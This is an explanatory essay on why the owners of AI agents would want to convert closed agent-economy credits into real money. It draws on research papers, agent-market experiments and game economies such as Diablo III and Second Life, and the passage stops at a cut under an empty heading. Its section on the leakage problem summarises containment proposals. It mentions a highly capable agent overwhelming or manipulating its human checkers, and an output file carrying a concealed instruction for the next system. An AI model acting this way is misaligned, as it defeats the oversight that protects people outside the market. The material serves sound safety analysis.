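# Why the owners of AI agents would push to take money out of closed agent economies

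## What is a sandboxed AI agent economy, and who owns what the agents earn?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. It searches, negotiates, writes and runs code, and increasingly pays for things. When many agents buy services from one another, they start to form an economy, with prices, specialists and the possibility of a crash. A sandboxed agent economy is a proposed arrangement in which agents would trade inside a bounded market, perhaps in a currency that exists only there, so that a failure in that market does not spread to the human economy.

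The proposal comes from AI safety research and is mainly concerned with the risk that agents will collude, malfunction or escape supervision. But agents have owners, and a firm that puts a capable agent into a closed market will, if things go well, accumulate currency that it cannot spend anywhere else. The firm may well prefer ordinary money. It could ask for an exchange, find an unofficial buyer, lobby for looser rules, or move its agent to a market with no boundary. Whether such a boundary could last depends partly on how strong these pressures are and whether they grow with the market.

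### The boundary and its purpose

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto define a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. Someone may build a sandbox economy on purpose, for instance to run safe experiments, or it may grow spontaneously as companies adopt agents for their own reasons. Permeability is how much events inside the sandbox can affect the outside economy, and vice versa.

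The dimensions vary independently. A laboratory could deliberately build a sealed market, while a city could deliberately build one with openings, which it would need if agents were to manage its delivery vehicles, a pilot project the paper suggests. An unplanned economy might end up partly closed because people and machines found it awkward to pay each other. By default, Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast, unplanned and highly permeable agent economy. They concede that the word "sandbox" adds little at the extreme, since a fully permeable and unplanned sandbox is just AI agents taking part in the existing economy.

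The main reason to build a boundary is to limit contagion. The paper cites high-frequency trading, in which programs much simpler than today's agents buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, and the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse it attributes to automated trading. Agents bargaining with each other would also act too fast for a person to step in. A similar crash among agents could spread from a permeable economy to ordinary firms and households, while an insulated economy would keep most of the losses in the accounts inside it.

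They write that insulation may only ever be partial, and that it depends among other things on how much of all economic activity passes through the sandbox. A market that handles one percent of a country's bookkeeping can fail with little effect outside it. If it handled most of the bookkeeping, its failure would disrupt the firms outside, whatever currency it used, because they would have no accounts to work from.

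Tomašev and colleagues treat permeability as a collective property, which results from many people's choices and which no single actor controls. Changing it therefore means solving a collective action problem, because each participant may do better by keeping its own opening to the outside even if all of them would gain from every opening being narrower. Tomašev and colleagues give this as a reason why a permeable economy is the likely outcome.

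### A separate currency

One way to lower permeability is to give agents their own currency. If agents settle trades in dollars, a pricing spiral among them immediately changes dollar balances and affects anyone relying on that money. With a separate currency, the spiral first changes balances in that currency, and the financial damage reaches dollars only as fast as somebody exchanges one for the other, so limiting exchange can slow the damage.

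Tomašev and colleagues would let money move between the agent economy and the human one, since they think a fully sealed sandbox would be useless. Money might flow in when a firm buys agent currency to secure a budget of AI computing, and out when a firm converts agent currency into a budget for acting in the real world. They want regulation, possibly with human oversight, to stop this exchange from undermining the insulation, but they set no exchange rate or cap in that passage. Elsewhere they discuss community currencies, which are local currencies issued by citizens' groups, companies and public bodies. There they cite stricter design principles, under which holders can exchange the money only up to a fairly low limit or not at all.

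Another proposed use of the agent currency is to grant every user the same initial amount, so that their agents can bid for scarce computing power or data with equal purchasing power. This gives whoever runs the market a further reason to restrict exchange between the currency and dollars, because rich users could end that equality by buying more.

### One firm and its credits

Suppose a small firm runs an agent that cleans data. Other agents send it customer lists or sensor logs, and it removes duplicates, fixes dates and returns the file. The firm has placed the agent in a sandbox where a typical job earns 40 credits, and after some months the account holds 10,000 credits.

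The firm is the *deployer*. A deployer is the firm or person the agent acts for, who pays the agent's costs and owns its gains. The *operator* runs the sandbox, sets its rules and controls its boundary, and might be a company, a consortium or a public agency. A *venue* is any market, sealed or open, where the deployer can place the agent, such as this sandbox or an ordinary freelance site that accepts agents.

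The 10,000 units are *closed credit* if the firm can spend them inside the economy but the issuer will not exchange them for money. A *cash-out* is any conversion of credits, or goods bought with credits, into ordinary money, whether or not the operator approves. For example, the firm might sell its balance to another firm for dollars without the operator's knowledge, or buy software inside and resell it outside. *Redemption* is a cash-out in which the issuer itself exchanges its credits for money, usually at face value. An operator that offered redemption freely would no longer be issuing closed credit. The currency in *Virtual Agent Economies*, which has a supervised exchange, falls between closed and freely redeemable credit, depending on how often the supervisors approve exchanges.

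Suppose each credit has a face value of one dollar. The *inside value*, v, is what a credit is worth to a holder who can only spend it inside the sandbox. If only other agents' services are for sale there, and the firm would pay at most 70 cents in cash for what one credit buys, then v is 0.70 for this firm. It may be close to 1 for another firm that needs those services every day. The *exit discount* is the share of face value that a holder gives up to receive money instead of credits. If somebody pays the firm $8,000 for its 10,000 credits, the exit discount is 20 percent, and the firm is $1,000 better off than if it had spent them on services worth $7,000 to it.

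### Whose earnings?

All of this assumes that the credits belong to the firm and not to the agent. This fits the usual economic definition of AI agents, which Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, describe as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of human principals. But the assumption is not universal. *AESP* (2026), which presents a payment protocol for agents, distinguishes agents that hold their own wallets on open payment networks from agents that act strictly as legally accountable extensions of a particular person. Its protocol serves the second kind. It sits between the person's devices and the accounts the agent pays from, and enforces limits the person has set.

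*The Agent Economy* (2026) sets out the opposite vision, in which agents have identities independent of any human operator, own assets and hold cryptographic wallets. The data-cleaning firm would then have no claim on the 10,000 credits, and any pressure for money would have to come from the agent itself, which might need dollars for its computing bills. But as Tomašev and colleagues observe, today's economic infrastructure serves only people and companies, so an agent that earns dollars generally needs a person's or company's account to put them in.

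Safety proposals also tend to tie agents to their owners. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping group, proposes admitting an agent to the market only if its cryptographic identifier is linked to its owner's verified legal identity. The rule would also cover agents created by other agents. It is meant to hold a real person or company accountable for any harm, but the same record would also show who can claim an agent's profits.

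The firm's ownership would be conditional. Under the same proposal, an agent would post a bond before taking on high-consequence tasks and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer verified malice or negligence. The market could also freeze the staked assets of an agent that breached trust. The firm would bear these losses. Its credits would be like air miles, usable only as the issuer's rules allowed.

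### The leakage problem

*Distributional AGI Safety* addresses a different risk from market crashes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any task that people routinely perform, might first emerge from a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another, even if no single model in the network qualifies as AGI. This could happen in a market for skills, so Tomašev and colleagues propose market design as the first of four layers of defence. The insulation they propose covers more than money. Agents would reach outside data only through vetted gateways, and a person would check outputs such as code, messages and financial transactions before they affected real systems. In addition to this economic boundary, the paper proposes technical containment, which confines each agent's program to its own controlled environment.

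The market has economic value because what happens in it can affect the real world, but every channel that allows this could also let dangerous capabilities out or let a failure begin to cascade. The paper calls this the leakage problem. The data-cleaning agent's files have to leave the sandbox to benefit a hospital or shop, but a file that leaves might contain a concealed instruction aimed at the next system that reads it. A person can inspect one file, but the agent may return thousands a day. The paper accepts that human checking is likely necessary but may be insufficient, because a highly capable system could overwhelm the checkers or manipulate them. Its compromise is a sandbox with defined, monitored and gated channels, and it calls for prototypes in narrow uses to find out how to design the gates.

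In that account, the agents press for wider gates, but their deployers would have more obvious reasons to do so. A cash-out is one of the channels, and its benefit is unusually easy to assign because every dollar that passes through goes to a particular firm. The added risk falls mostly on everyone else, so a firm deciding whether to ask for a wider gate would give that risk little weight unless liability or conscience made it do so, while still counting the full gain. This is a prediction from incentives, and existing agent economies offer little evidence to test it.

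### What exists so far

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a one-week market in which AI agents traded belongings on behalf of staff at its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees took part, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they might sell or buy, and their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without human help. The agents struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000, or about $58 a participant. Afterwards the employees met and handed over the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

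Project Deal was intentional and permeable. Both the goods and the budgets crossed the boundary. Each employee received a gift card for their $100 budget, plus the value of what their agent had sold and minus the value of what it had bought, so the gains went to the humans. The payout was part of the set-up, so nobody had to lobby for it, and the experiment provides no evidence of what owners do when an operator refuses to pay.

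Anthropic's market hints that owners may not watch their agents' results closely. Anthropic ran three parallel versions of the market without carrying out the deals, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. Participants did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. Owners who cannot tell good earnings from bad may not press very hard to have them paid out. But people missing a few dollars' difference on a used bicycle is weak evidence of what a company's finance department would notice.

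Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, had less to cash out. Employees across six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade for one they would enjoy.

Some research systems use money that stays inside the system. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, describes one from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents bid for the chance to act on a problem and earn or lose virtual money according to their contributions. Other projects also study trade in which no outside owner has a stake. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides an open-source simulated market for controlled experiments. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that need energy to keep running start to produce and exchange without explicit economic instructions. Researchers can learn a good deal from these systems about how agents trade, but almost nothing about how deployers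 behave, because no outside firm stands to collect what the agents earn.

Some commercial projects are open venues, such as the one reported in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026). As of October 2026, no deliberately sealed agent economy appears to be operating at scale, so there is no record of deployers trying to take money out of one. Evidence on what they would do has to come from people and firms that held value in other restricted forms: players with game currency, companies with blocked or offshore cash, customers with unspent gift balances, and depositors in banks. Some of these comparisons fit better than others. For instance, many players buy game currency for fun, while a deployer enters the market to earn.

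## Why would deployers want their gains in real money?

A firm whose agent has earned 10,000 credits by cleaning data has made a profit that it can spend only on other agents' services. It has to pay its staff and landlord in ordinary money, and usually the company that supplies the agent's model too. Some firms will not mind, because they buy so much inside the sandbox that credits are nearly as useful to them as dollars. Others have several distinct reasons to want real money, so an operator who removes one may leave the rest in place.

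### Bills in one currency, earnings in another

An agent's main running cost is the model behind it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawCoin*, propose a digital currency tied to the price of AI computing, and they start from the fact that an agent without money for its next model call cannot do anything at all. They track each agent's treasury, the funds it has to work with, using a simple equation:

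next balance = balance + revenue − operating cost

The equation has the same form in any currency, but what a balance will buy depends on the currency and on the price of computing at the time. The equation also needs every term to be in the same unit, and in a closed economy they may not be.

Suppose the data-cleaning agent earns 5,000 credits a month and its model provider charges $3,000 a month. The provider does not take credits, so each month the firm gains 5,000 credits and loses $3,000. If the firm counted each credit as a dollar, its books would show a gain of 2,000 a month. But if it began with $12,000 in the bank, it would run out of dollars after four months and could no longer run its agent, despite having earned 20,000 credits.

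With access to an exchange, the firm could pay the bill by selling credits. At an exit discount of 20 percent, it would have to sell 3,750 credits a month, or three quarters of what the agent earns, for as long as the agent works. If the inside value of a credit to the firm, v, is 60 cents or less, the month's 5,000 credits are worth no more to it than the $3,000 it spends to earn them, and without a cash-out it may as well switch the agent off.

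Tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are a poor substitute for dollars. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) calls them the de facto currency of AI because providers everywhere bill by them, but they measure usage, as kilowatt-hours do on an electricity bill. Li and colleagues point out that most commercial providers set their prices in ordinary money, that customers cannot transfer token quotas from one agent to another, and that a balance prepaid to one vendor cannot be used at another.

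Those prepaid balances are also a kind of closed credit, and firms tolerate them. But a firm that prepays chooses how much to buy and can buy a week's supply at a time. A deployer that earns credits has much less control over how many it holds, because it accumulates more of them as its agent does better.

The agent cannot take over its owner's bill either. *The Agent Economy* notes that current agents have no legal identity of their own. The deployer signs the contract with the model provider, and the provider will pursue the deployer if the bill is not paid.

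### Return, rules and concentration

A firm with no pressing bills may still want dollars, because it could use them outside the sandbox. This reasoning comes from ordinary corporate finance, and there is no evidence on it from agent markets so far. A firm with $100,000 of credits and a bank loan of the same size at 8 percent would save $8,000 a year in interest if it could redeem the credits at face value and repay the loan. Credits left in the sandbox would have to grow by 8 percent a year to match that, and they will not grow on their own in an account that pays no interest.

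Holders also face the risk that the operator will change the rules, and even a currency designed for redemption carries some of it. In the ClawCoin design, a holder can redeem coins from a reserve for USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. But the system's governors can change the price index and the risk limits after a delay, and a separate group of key-holders can pause the system in an emergency. If the reserve runs low, redemptions wait in a queue.

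Li and colleagues tested the queue on a prototype by having many holders redeem at once. Within five periods, the system honoured all the requests after a mild rise in the price index, 92 percent after a sharper, two-step rise, and 61 percent after a sustained rise, when it also paused itself. The queue is meant to stop a run from emptying the reserve, and no holder suffered a forced loss. But the delay would still be a problem for a firm that has to pay wages before its money arrives.

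If the operator raised the price of what credits buy, attached an expiry date to them or froze an account, a firm holding closed credit would have no claim to enforce and could only complain. In a sandbox that exists for safety, this risk is part of the design, because an operator able to halt a pricing spiral within minutes can also halt the accounts of honest firms caught up in it. The more readily the operator steps in to protect outsiders, the riskier it becomes for the firms inside to hold a balance, so the safety powers would create some of the wish to cash out.

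The remaining motive is to avoid concentrated risk. A firm that keeps its savings in the venue where its agent works is like an employee whose pension is all in the employer's shares. If the venue declines, the firm's income falls just as its savings lose value. An insurer or a pension fund would not willingly accept that position, and a finance director with a large credit balance would have trouble defending it.

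A similar risk already exists on open markets. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, describes how the Virtuals platform routes all trading in its agents' tokens through one base currency, VIRTUAL. Someone who holds ten agents' tokens has spread the risk that any one agent fails, but all ten holdings still depend on the platform. *Toward Web 4.0* also cites work by Mafrur which finds that most AI tokens serve mainly for speculation. Speculators chose their exposure, while a deployer acquires it by selling services, although speculators can also sell whenever they find a buyer.

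### Reasons to leave the money inside

However, a sandbox may offer better returns than the outside. Suppose a firm can grow its credits by 15 percent a year by reinvesting them in more agents, while money outside grows by 8 percent, and the firm will face a 20 percent exit discount whenever it leaves. If it takes out 100 credits now, it gets $80, which grows to $86.40 in a year. If it waits a year, it has 115 credits and gets $92. The discount reduces both sums by the same proportion, so it does not affect the choice between leaving now and leaving later. A firm that wants dollars eventually, but not yet, therefore only needs to compare the two growth rates. A young market with plenty to invest in could keep its money for years under rules that would drive money out of a mature one.

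Some holders will also have steady uses for credits. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for different people. One gives up some of its user's preferences in exchange for agent currency, which it can spend on requests that matter more to that user. Someone with a constant stream of such requests gets close to full value from each credit and has little reason to sell credits for dollars at a discount.

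Computing could be the most important of these uses. Agents need it constantly, so a credit that reliably bought model calls might suit a deployer better than a dollar does. Li and colleagues simulated a fixed treasury as the price of computing changed. The amount of work a dollar balance could pay for fell by 24.7 percent at worst, compared with 1.9 percent for a balance in their currency. This steadiness is almost true by definition, since the currency follows the price of computing and the simulation supplied the prices. But the reasoning holds for any firm whose main cost is computing, because it is safer with savings that rise in value when its bills rise.

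In another test, eight agents traded for 500 rounds, and an agent went bankrupt once its treasury could not cover its expected costs for the next three rounds. Four agents survived when they traded in USDC and six when they traded in ClawCoin. Eight agents are too few to prove much. Even if the result holds, it favours a currency that follows the price of computing, which need not be a closed one. ClawCoin holders can redeem their coins, and agents are expected to keep some USDC for payments outside the system.

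A closed sandbox could come closer to this by accepting credits for model calls. The data-cleaning firm would then have one balance instead of two, and would lose its most urgent reason to cash out. But the operator, instead of the firm, would owe dollars to the model provider, and would have to raise them through fees, a subsidy or sales of new credits to incoming firms. Even an operator that owned its data centres would have to buy chips and electricity with dollars.

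Tax could encourage a firm either to cash out or to wait. If the authorities tax credits only when a firm withdraws them, the firm can postpone the tax by waiting, and it has a strong reason to do so if it expects a lower rate later. If they tax credits as the firm earns them, the firm owes dollars on income it holds as credits, which gives it another reason to cash out. Which rule applies would depend on the country and on how its law classifies the credits. Li and colleagues expect the same uncertainty for their own currency, which might count as stored value, a prepaid instrument or a claim on a reserve, depending on where and how people use it.

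### Cashing out, complaining or moving on

A deployer with more reasons to want dollars than to keep credits still has to decide what to do about it. Economists often describe such decisions with terms from Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which is about how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. Hirschman (1974) revisits the book in an article of the same name and restates the basic choice. Dissatisfied customers or members can leave (exit), or they can spend time, effort and perhaps money trying to change things (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes leaving harder, and so gives voice more of a chance.

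A cash-out is a partial exit, in which the firm withdraws its money but keeps its agent working in the venue. Moving the agent to another venue is a fuller exit, although in a closed system the balance stays behind. Lobbying the operator to open or widen an exchange is voice. These terms fit imperfectly because the book was about decline, and a sandbox that never offered redemption has not declined by continuing to refuse it. Firms will also have joined knowing the rules. But a rule that cost a firm nothing when it held 500 credits may cost it a good deal when it holds 500,000, making the venue worse for that firm even though the rule is the same.

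Few companies feel much loyalty to a marketplace. In the 1974 article, Hirschman corrects his earlier view that a customer without loyalty loses nothing by leaving. A business that buys a specialised part may have spent time and money teaching its supplier to make it, and would have to do so again with a new one, so both sides have more reason to work out their differences. The data-cleaning firm might be in a similar position if it had tuned its agent to the sandbox's file formats and built up a good record with other agents. It would lose both by moving, so it would have a reason to lobby first.

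If one firm persuades the operator to allow withdrawals, every account holder benefits, including those who did nothing, so each firm would prefer that another did the lobbying. Hirschman observes that people who seem apathetic often care strongly but hope someone else will make the effort. Many firms in a sandbox might therefore dislike its exchange rules even if none of them complains. Large account holders are a partial exception, because they might gain enough from a new rule to pay for a campaign alone.

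His examples suggest that people are more likely to choose exit when the issue is money. Shareholders who disliked a company's management traditionally sold their shares, and seriously tried to use their influence only over public questions such as pollution and racial discrimination. A deployer's wish for dollars is private and financial, so on this pattern the deployer would sell without complaining. But shareholders can sell within minutes. Where selling is hard or forbidden, a deployer may lobby instead.

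Each response also affects the others. Lowenstein (2025), writing about the book, notes that easy exit weakens voice, but that voice is effective only if exit remains possible. He gives the example of Cuba, where the government has tolerated some emigration because it reduces the potential for unrest at home. An operator might likewise tolerate a small unofficial market in credits, because the firms that use it would otherwise demand reform. A firm with a large trapped balance has a strong reason to complain but cannot threaten to take the balance away. It can threaten to withdraw its agent, along with the fees and services the agent would have brought in future.

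An operator would learn more from complaints than from departures. In Lowenstein's example, a restaurant knows what is wrong when a diner says the hamburger is overcooked, but has to guess if the diner just stops coming. Similarly, an operator that sees credits selling for 80 cents cannot tell whether the sellers need money for model bills, distrust its rules or have run out of things to buy, and each problem would call for a different remedy.

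### When is a balance worth taking out?

A holder can decide whether to cash out with a short calculation. Let B be the face value of the balance in dollars and v, as before, the inside value of a credit. Let t be the fee or discount the holder pays to cash out, and q the share of the balance it expects to lose to penalties. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the operator will confiscate everything, q is 0.1. Let F be the fixed cost of finding a route out, including lawyers, the search for a buyer and any transfer software.

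If the holder spends the balance inside, it gets value worth vB. If it withdraws the balance, it expects B(1 − t − q) − F in money. Withdrawal is the better choice when the money exceeds the inside value, that is, when

B(1 − v − t − q) > F

If v = 0.6, t = 0.1, q = 0.1 and F = $20,000, the bracket equals 0.2. Each dollar of face value then gains 20 cents by leaving, so a balance must reach $100,000 for those gains to cover the fixed cost. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured them for a sandboxed agent economy.

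| Balance at face value | Value if spent inside | Expected money if withdrawn | Gain from withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $780,000 | $180,000 |

The owner of $50,000 stays and the owner of $1 million leaves, although both face the same rules and value a credit equally. This is the simplest reason to expect more pressure as balances grow, but it applies only while a credit is worth more outside the sandbox than inside. If the sandbox improved until v reached 0.8, the bracket would be zero, and even the owner of a billion dollars would stay because there would be no gain to cover the fixed cost.

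The data-cleaning firm's $1,000 gain from selling its credits at 80 cents fits the same formula, with v at 0.7, t at 0.2, and q and F at zero.

An operator who wants to keep money inside can raise v, t or q, and adding a tenth to any of them has the same effect in the formula. The effect on the holder is very different, because raising v gives firms better things to buy, while raising q threatens them with confiscation and might deter them from joining at all. Many companies would also refuse to break an operator's rules whatever the odds of getting caught, so the formula describes them only where the operator permits the route. Where it is forbidden, they can only lobby or move the agent, and the decision to move depends more on future earnings than on the balance already held.

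The formula treats v as fixed, which is its most serious fault for large balances. A firm buys the most useful services first. Suppose the owner of $1 million can spend $200,000 on services worth 90 cents on the dollar to it, and the remaining $800,000 only on services worth 30 cents. The average v is 0.42, and withdrawing everything would gain $360,000. But the firm does better to keep the $200,000 and withdraw the rest, which gains $380,000. As a balance outgrows its uses, v falls for each additional credit, so more of the balance is worth withdrawing. The starting example, which sets v at 0.6 for both owners, probably understates how differently the small and large owners would behave.

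The formula also values every dollar at exactly a dollar, but a dollar is worth more than that to a firm about to miss a payment. If the data-cleaning firm cannot find $3,000 for its model provider, it loses the 5,000 credits that its agent would have earned next month, and perhaps its customers too. It would rationally sell credits at a steeper discount than the formula allows. Conversely, a firm that expects the operator to open an official exchange next year may wait, even if leaving now has a higher value under the formula.

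Holders can also spread the fixed cost F over repeated withdrawals or share it with others. A firm whose $50,000 balance refills each year gains $10,000 a year before the fixed cost, so by reusing the same route it recovers its $20,000 after two years and profits from the third. Ten firms with $50,000 each could pay $2,000 apiece for a common route and each come out $8,000 ahead on a single withdrawal, which none of them would have made alone. The total that leaves therefore depends on the combined balances of many accounts and on which holders can cooperate.

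Automation might lower F much further, since deployers already give agents work like searching for buyers, comparing offers and drafting contracts. With v at 0.7, t and q at 0.1 each, and a fixed cost of $20,000, the data-cleaning firm would keep its money inside until it had $200,000. If an agent could find the route for $500, the threshold would be $5,000, half of what the firm already holds.

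## What happened when game operators offered an official way to cash out?

When an operator offers its own way to cash out, the holder no longer has to search for a buyer or risk confiscation. In that calculation, F and q fall almost to zero, and the fee, t, is the main cost left. Several game companies have let players cash out currencies and goods they earned by playing. One prominent attempt closed after 21 months, while others have lasted two decades.

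### Diablo III

In Diablo III, a 2012 game from Blizzard Entertainment, players kill monsters and collect the weapons and armour that drop from them. Better equipment lets them fight harder monsters, which drop better equipment still. Earlier Diablo games had no good central place to trade these items, so players bought them for real money from outside dealers, and fraud was common. Blizzard said it wanted to replace this grey market with a safe one, in answers to players' questions that the fan site Blizzplanet reposted. Mike Morhaime, who ran the company, said the plan would give "convenience and peace of mind" to players who might otherwise go to third parties, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Blizzard to remove real-money auction house from Diablo III*.

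Blizzard built one Diablo 3 auction house for trade in gold, the game's currency, and another for trade in real money. The real-money house opened in the Americas on 12 June 2012 with a maximum price of $250 an item. Many items were soon selling at that limit, according to International Business Times UK's *Diablo 3 Real-Money Auction House*.

Game Informer's *Blizzard Details Diablo III Auction House Fees* (2012) lists the fees. Blizzard took $1 from each sale of equipment, which had a minimum price of $1.25, and 15 percent from sales of commodities such as gems. The seller could leave the proceeds in a Battle.net account, a closed wallet much like the one on the game store Steam, or send them to PayPal for a further 15 percent. The seller of a $250 sword therefore received $249 in the wallet or $211.65 in cash.

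Kotaku Australia pointed out that money left in the wallet could never be cashed out later, though it could buy Blizzard's games or more items from the auction house. For a seller choosing between cash and wallet credit, t was therefore 0.15, and cash was the better choice whenever a dollar in the wallet was worth less than 85 cents to them. A player who was about to buy another Blizzard game anyway had no reason to pay the fee.

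Blizzard had expected only a small share of players to use the auction houses. But Jay Wilson, who had directed *Diablo III* until January 2013, said at the Game Developers Conference that March that almost every player used one house or the other and nearly half did so regularly, according to *Diablo III Director Admits Auction House Mistakes* (Biessener, 2013). MCV's *Diablo III auction houses hurt game, admits director* (2013) put the regular users at over 50 percent.

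Buying equipment worked much better than looking for it. Suppose, with invented drop rates, that one dropped item in 10,000 is excellent and a player sees 100 drops in an evening. That player will wait 100 evenings, on average, for an excellent find. But Diablo III still had more than three million players a month in early 2013, and if each played for one such evening, they would find about 30,000 excellent items between them. A newcomer with money could buy one within minutes, and after that almost nothing a monster dropped would be worth picking up. Wilson described the same effect in his talk, according to GamesRadar's summary, *Diablo III's auction houses "hurt the game," ex-director says*. Players could easily buy better gear than they found, which made the finds meaningless, and money became a stronger motive than killing Diablo.

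Wilson thought the gold auction house had done more harm than the real-money one, because far more people used it. This makes Diablo III weaker evidence against cash-outs. Most of the damage came from easy trade, so the game would have suffered much of it with only a gold auction house. The figure of nearly half measures how many players wanted to trade, and fewer must have wanted dollars.

A different danger appeared in May 2013, when a Diablo 3 update let players create gold from nothing. The update raised the limit on gold listed in one lot from 1 million to 10 million, and players discovered that cancelling a gold auction refunded double the amount listed, so each cancelled lot could create up to 10 million gold. According to Engadget's *Diablo 3 patch 1.08 has gold duplication bug, Blizzard working on fix* (2013), players reportedly duplicated trillions, and some spent the gold on valuable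 items and drove up prices. Blizzard shut the auction houses. Tom's Hardware's *Diablo 3 Auction Houses Down At Least Another 24 Hours* reported that Blizzard audited the transactions in both houses rather than restore the game to its state before the update, partly because restoring it would have wiped out honest players' progress.

A sandbox's boundary is supposed to contain this kind of failure. If the game had offered no way to cash out, the false gold could still have distorted prices, but Blizzard could have corrected the accounts afterwards. With a real-money market, a player could buy an item with false gold and sell it for dollars, which Blizzard would have had much more trouble recovering.

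Blizzard announced in September 2013 that it would close both auction houses. Production director Hight gave the official reason in *Diablo® III Auction House Update*, writing that despite its benefits the system "ultimately undermines Diablo's core game play: kill monsters to get cool loot". The houses closed on 18 March 2014. Helgeson (2014), in *Blizzard Closes Diablo III Auction House*, reported that Blizzard let the remaining auctions finish and gave players until 24 June to collect their gold and items.

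Yet according to Biessener's report, the auction houses had reduced fraud and effectively killed the grey market, as Blizzard intended. Even before the closure, Blizzard had begun to add powerful items bound to one account, so that players would hunt for their own. Binding items also prevents unofficial trade in them, because players can't transfer them. An agent economy could hardly copy this approach, because its agents have to be able to pay each other.

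### Second Life's exchange

Second Life, which Linden Lab opened in 2003, is a virtual world where residents make clothes, houses and furniture and sell them to one another for Linden dollars. Creators who want US dollars offer their Linden dollars for sale on an exchange called the LindeX, where software matches them with residents who want Linden dollars to spend. Linden Lab says it does not intervene directly in this market, according to Modemworld's *An Update from Linden Lab* (2025), an account of a call between the company and bloggers.

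The creator's US dollars therefore come from another resident. This is an official cash-out but not redemption, because Linden Lab does not promise to buy the currency back at any particular rate. If more people want to leave than to enter, the price falls until enough buyers appear, whereas a bank would have to find more cash. A similar but small fall happened in 2025, when supply exceeded demand and the Linden dollar had lost about 5 percent by July.

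Linden Lab can still influence the exchange rate through what it calls sinks. When it accepts Linden dollars for something that costs it nothing to provide, it can remove them from circulation, which leaves fewer for sale. It doesn't count subscriptions as a sink because they cost money to provide, and it would have to resell the Linden dollars to cover that cost. An agent-economy operator that accepted credits for model calls would have the same problem.

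The proceeds of a sale first go into the resident's Second Life account as US dollar credit, which the resident can use to pay Linden Lab's own fees. To withdraw the money, the resident must pass an identity check and request a transfer to PayPal or Skrill. According to a Linden Lab help page, the fee is 5 percent with a minimum of $3, so the rate is higher on withdrawals under $60 and reaches 15 percent on a $20 withdrawal. Linden Lab suggests withdrawing larger amounts less often, which spreads the fixed cost F in the formula over more money. Requests usually take five to ten business days. Linden Lab introduced real-time payouts, but they attracted fraudsters, and in 2025 it was working on account security before moving back towards them.

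Buying a game's currency can cost more than cashing it out. In June 2026, Linden Lab raised its fee for buying Linden dollars from 10 to 11 percent and doubled the maximum fee to $29.99, according to Modemworld's *LL Announces Second Life Fee Changes* (2026).

The latest payout figures, which Linden Lab supplied, come from GamesBeat's *Linden Lab has spent $1.3B building Second Life* (2024). The company had paid creators $1.1 billion since 2003, including $79 million in the year to June 2024. Residents traded about $650 million a year with each other, so creators cashed out roughly 12 cents for every dollar traded. The comparison is loose because one Linden dollar can change hands many times in a year, but it suggests that an economy can let people cash out without being drained of money.

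A few large earners probably account for much of the money that leaves. Of about 21,000 residents who earned something in 2023, nearly 15,000 made $1,000 or less. Another 139 made over $100,000, including 14 who made over $1 million, so together they earned at least $26.5 million.

Linden Lab regards the payouts as good for its world. Its *Updates to LindeX and Credit Processing Fees* describes a "virtuous circle" in which the prospect of real profit leads people to make better things for others to buy. Linden Lab also earns fees on the exchange, so it is not neutral, but the reasoning is sound because a creator has to make a virtual dress before selling it for money.

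### The in-world banks

Second Life did have a financial collapse, in banks that some residents had set up. The largest scandal involved Ginko Financial, which took deposits of Linden dollars through virtual cash machines and advertised high interest. Its depositors included Stephanie Roberts, a parks employee near Chicago, whose avatar earned 100 Linden dollars an hour hosting a bingo-like game. She had saved 39,000 Linden dollars, worth $144, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Fleecing of the Avatars* (2007).

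In the summer of 2007 Linden Lab banned gambling, which removed about 5 percent of the virtual economy, and a run on Ginko followed. Ginko kept only around 5 percent of deposits ready for withdrawal, according to Virtually Blind's *Ginko Financial Suspends then Limits Withdrawals* (2007), so it could not pay out more than that. It restricted withdrawals in July and then converted the deposits into "perpetual bonds". The bonds soon plunged in value and ceased to exist in October. Estimates of the total losses, which included Roberts's $144, run from $700,000 to $750,000.

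From 22 January 2008, Linden Lab banned anyone from offering interest in Second Life without proof of registration or a charter from a real-world authority. Its *Policy regarding inworld banks* says that several banks had defaulted, that others would probably do so because they promised unsustainable rates, and that the legal position was unclear. The company refused to regulate the banks itself. According to The Week's *A virtual bank crisis*, the ban started another run as depositors of about a dozen closed banks tried to recover their money.

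The LindeX kept working through all this. Ginko failed because it promised to return Linden dollars on demand and did not have them. The same kind of failure can happen in a currency with no official exchange into money, as it did with ISK, the currency of the space-trading game EVE Online. A player-run bank there collected about 8.9 trillion ISK from 6,000 users. Its top executive then took deposits and sold them for real cash on the black market, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Eve Online Game Player Embezzles Virtual Money, Creates Real Trouble*. A sandbox operator would therefore have to watch for deposit-taking among agents whether or not it allowed cash-outs.

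### Entropia Universe's fixed rate

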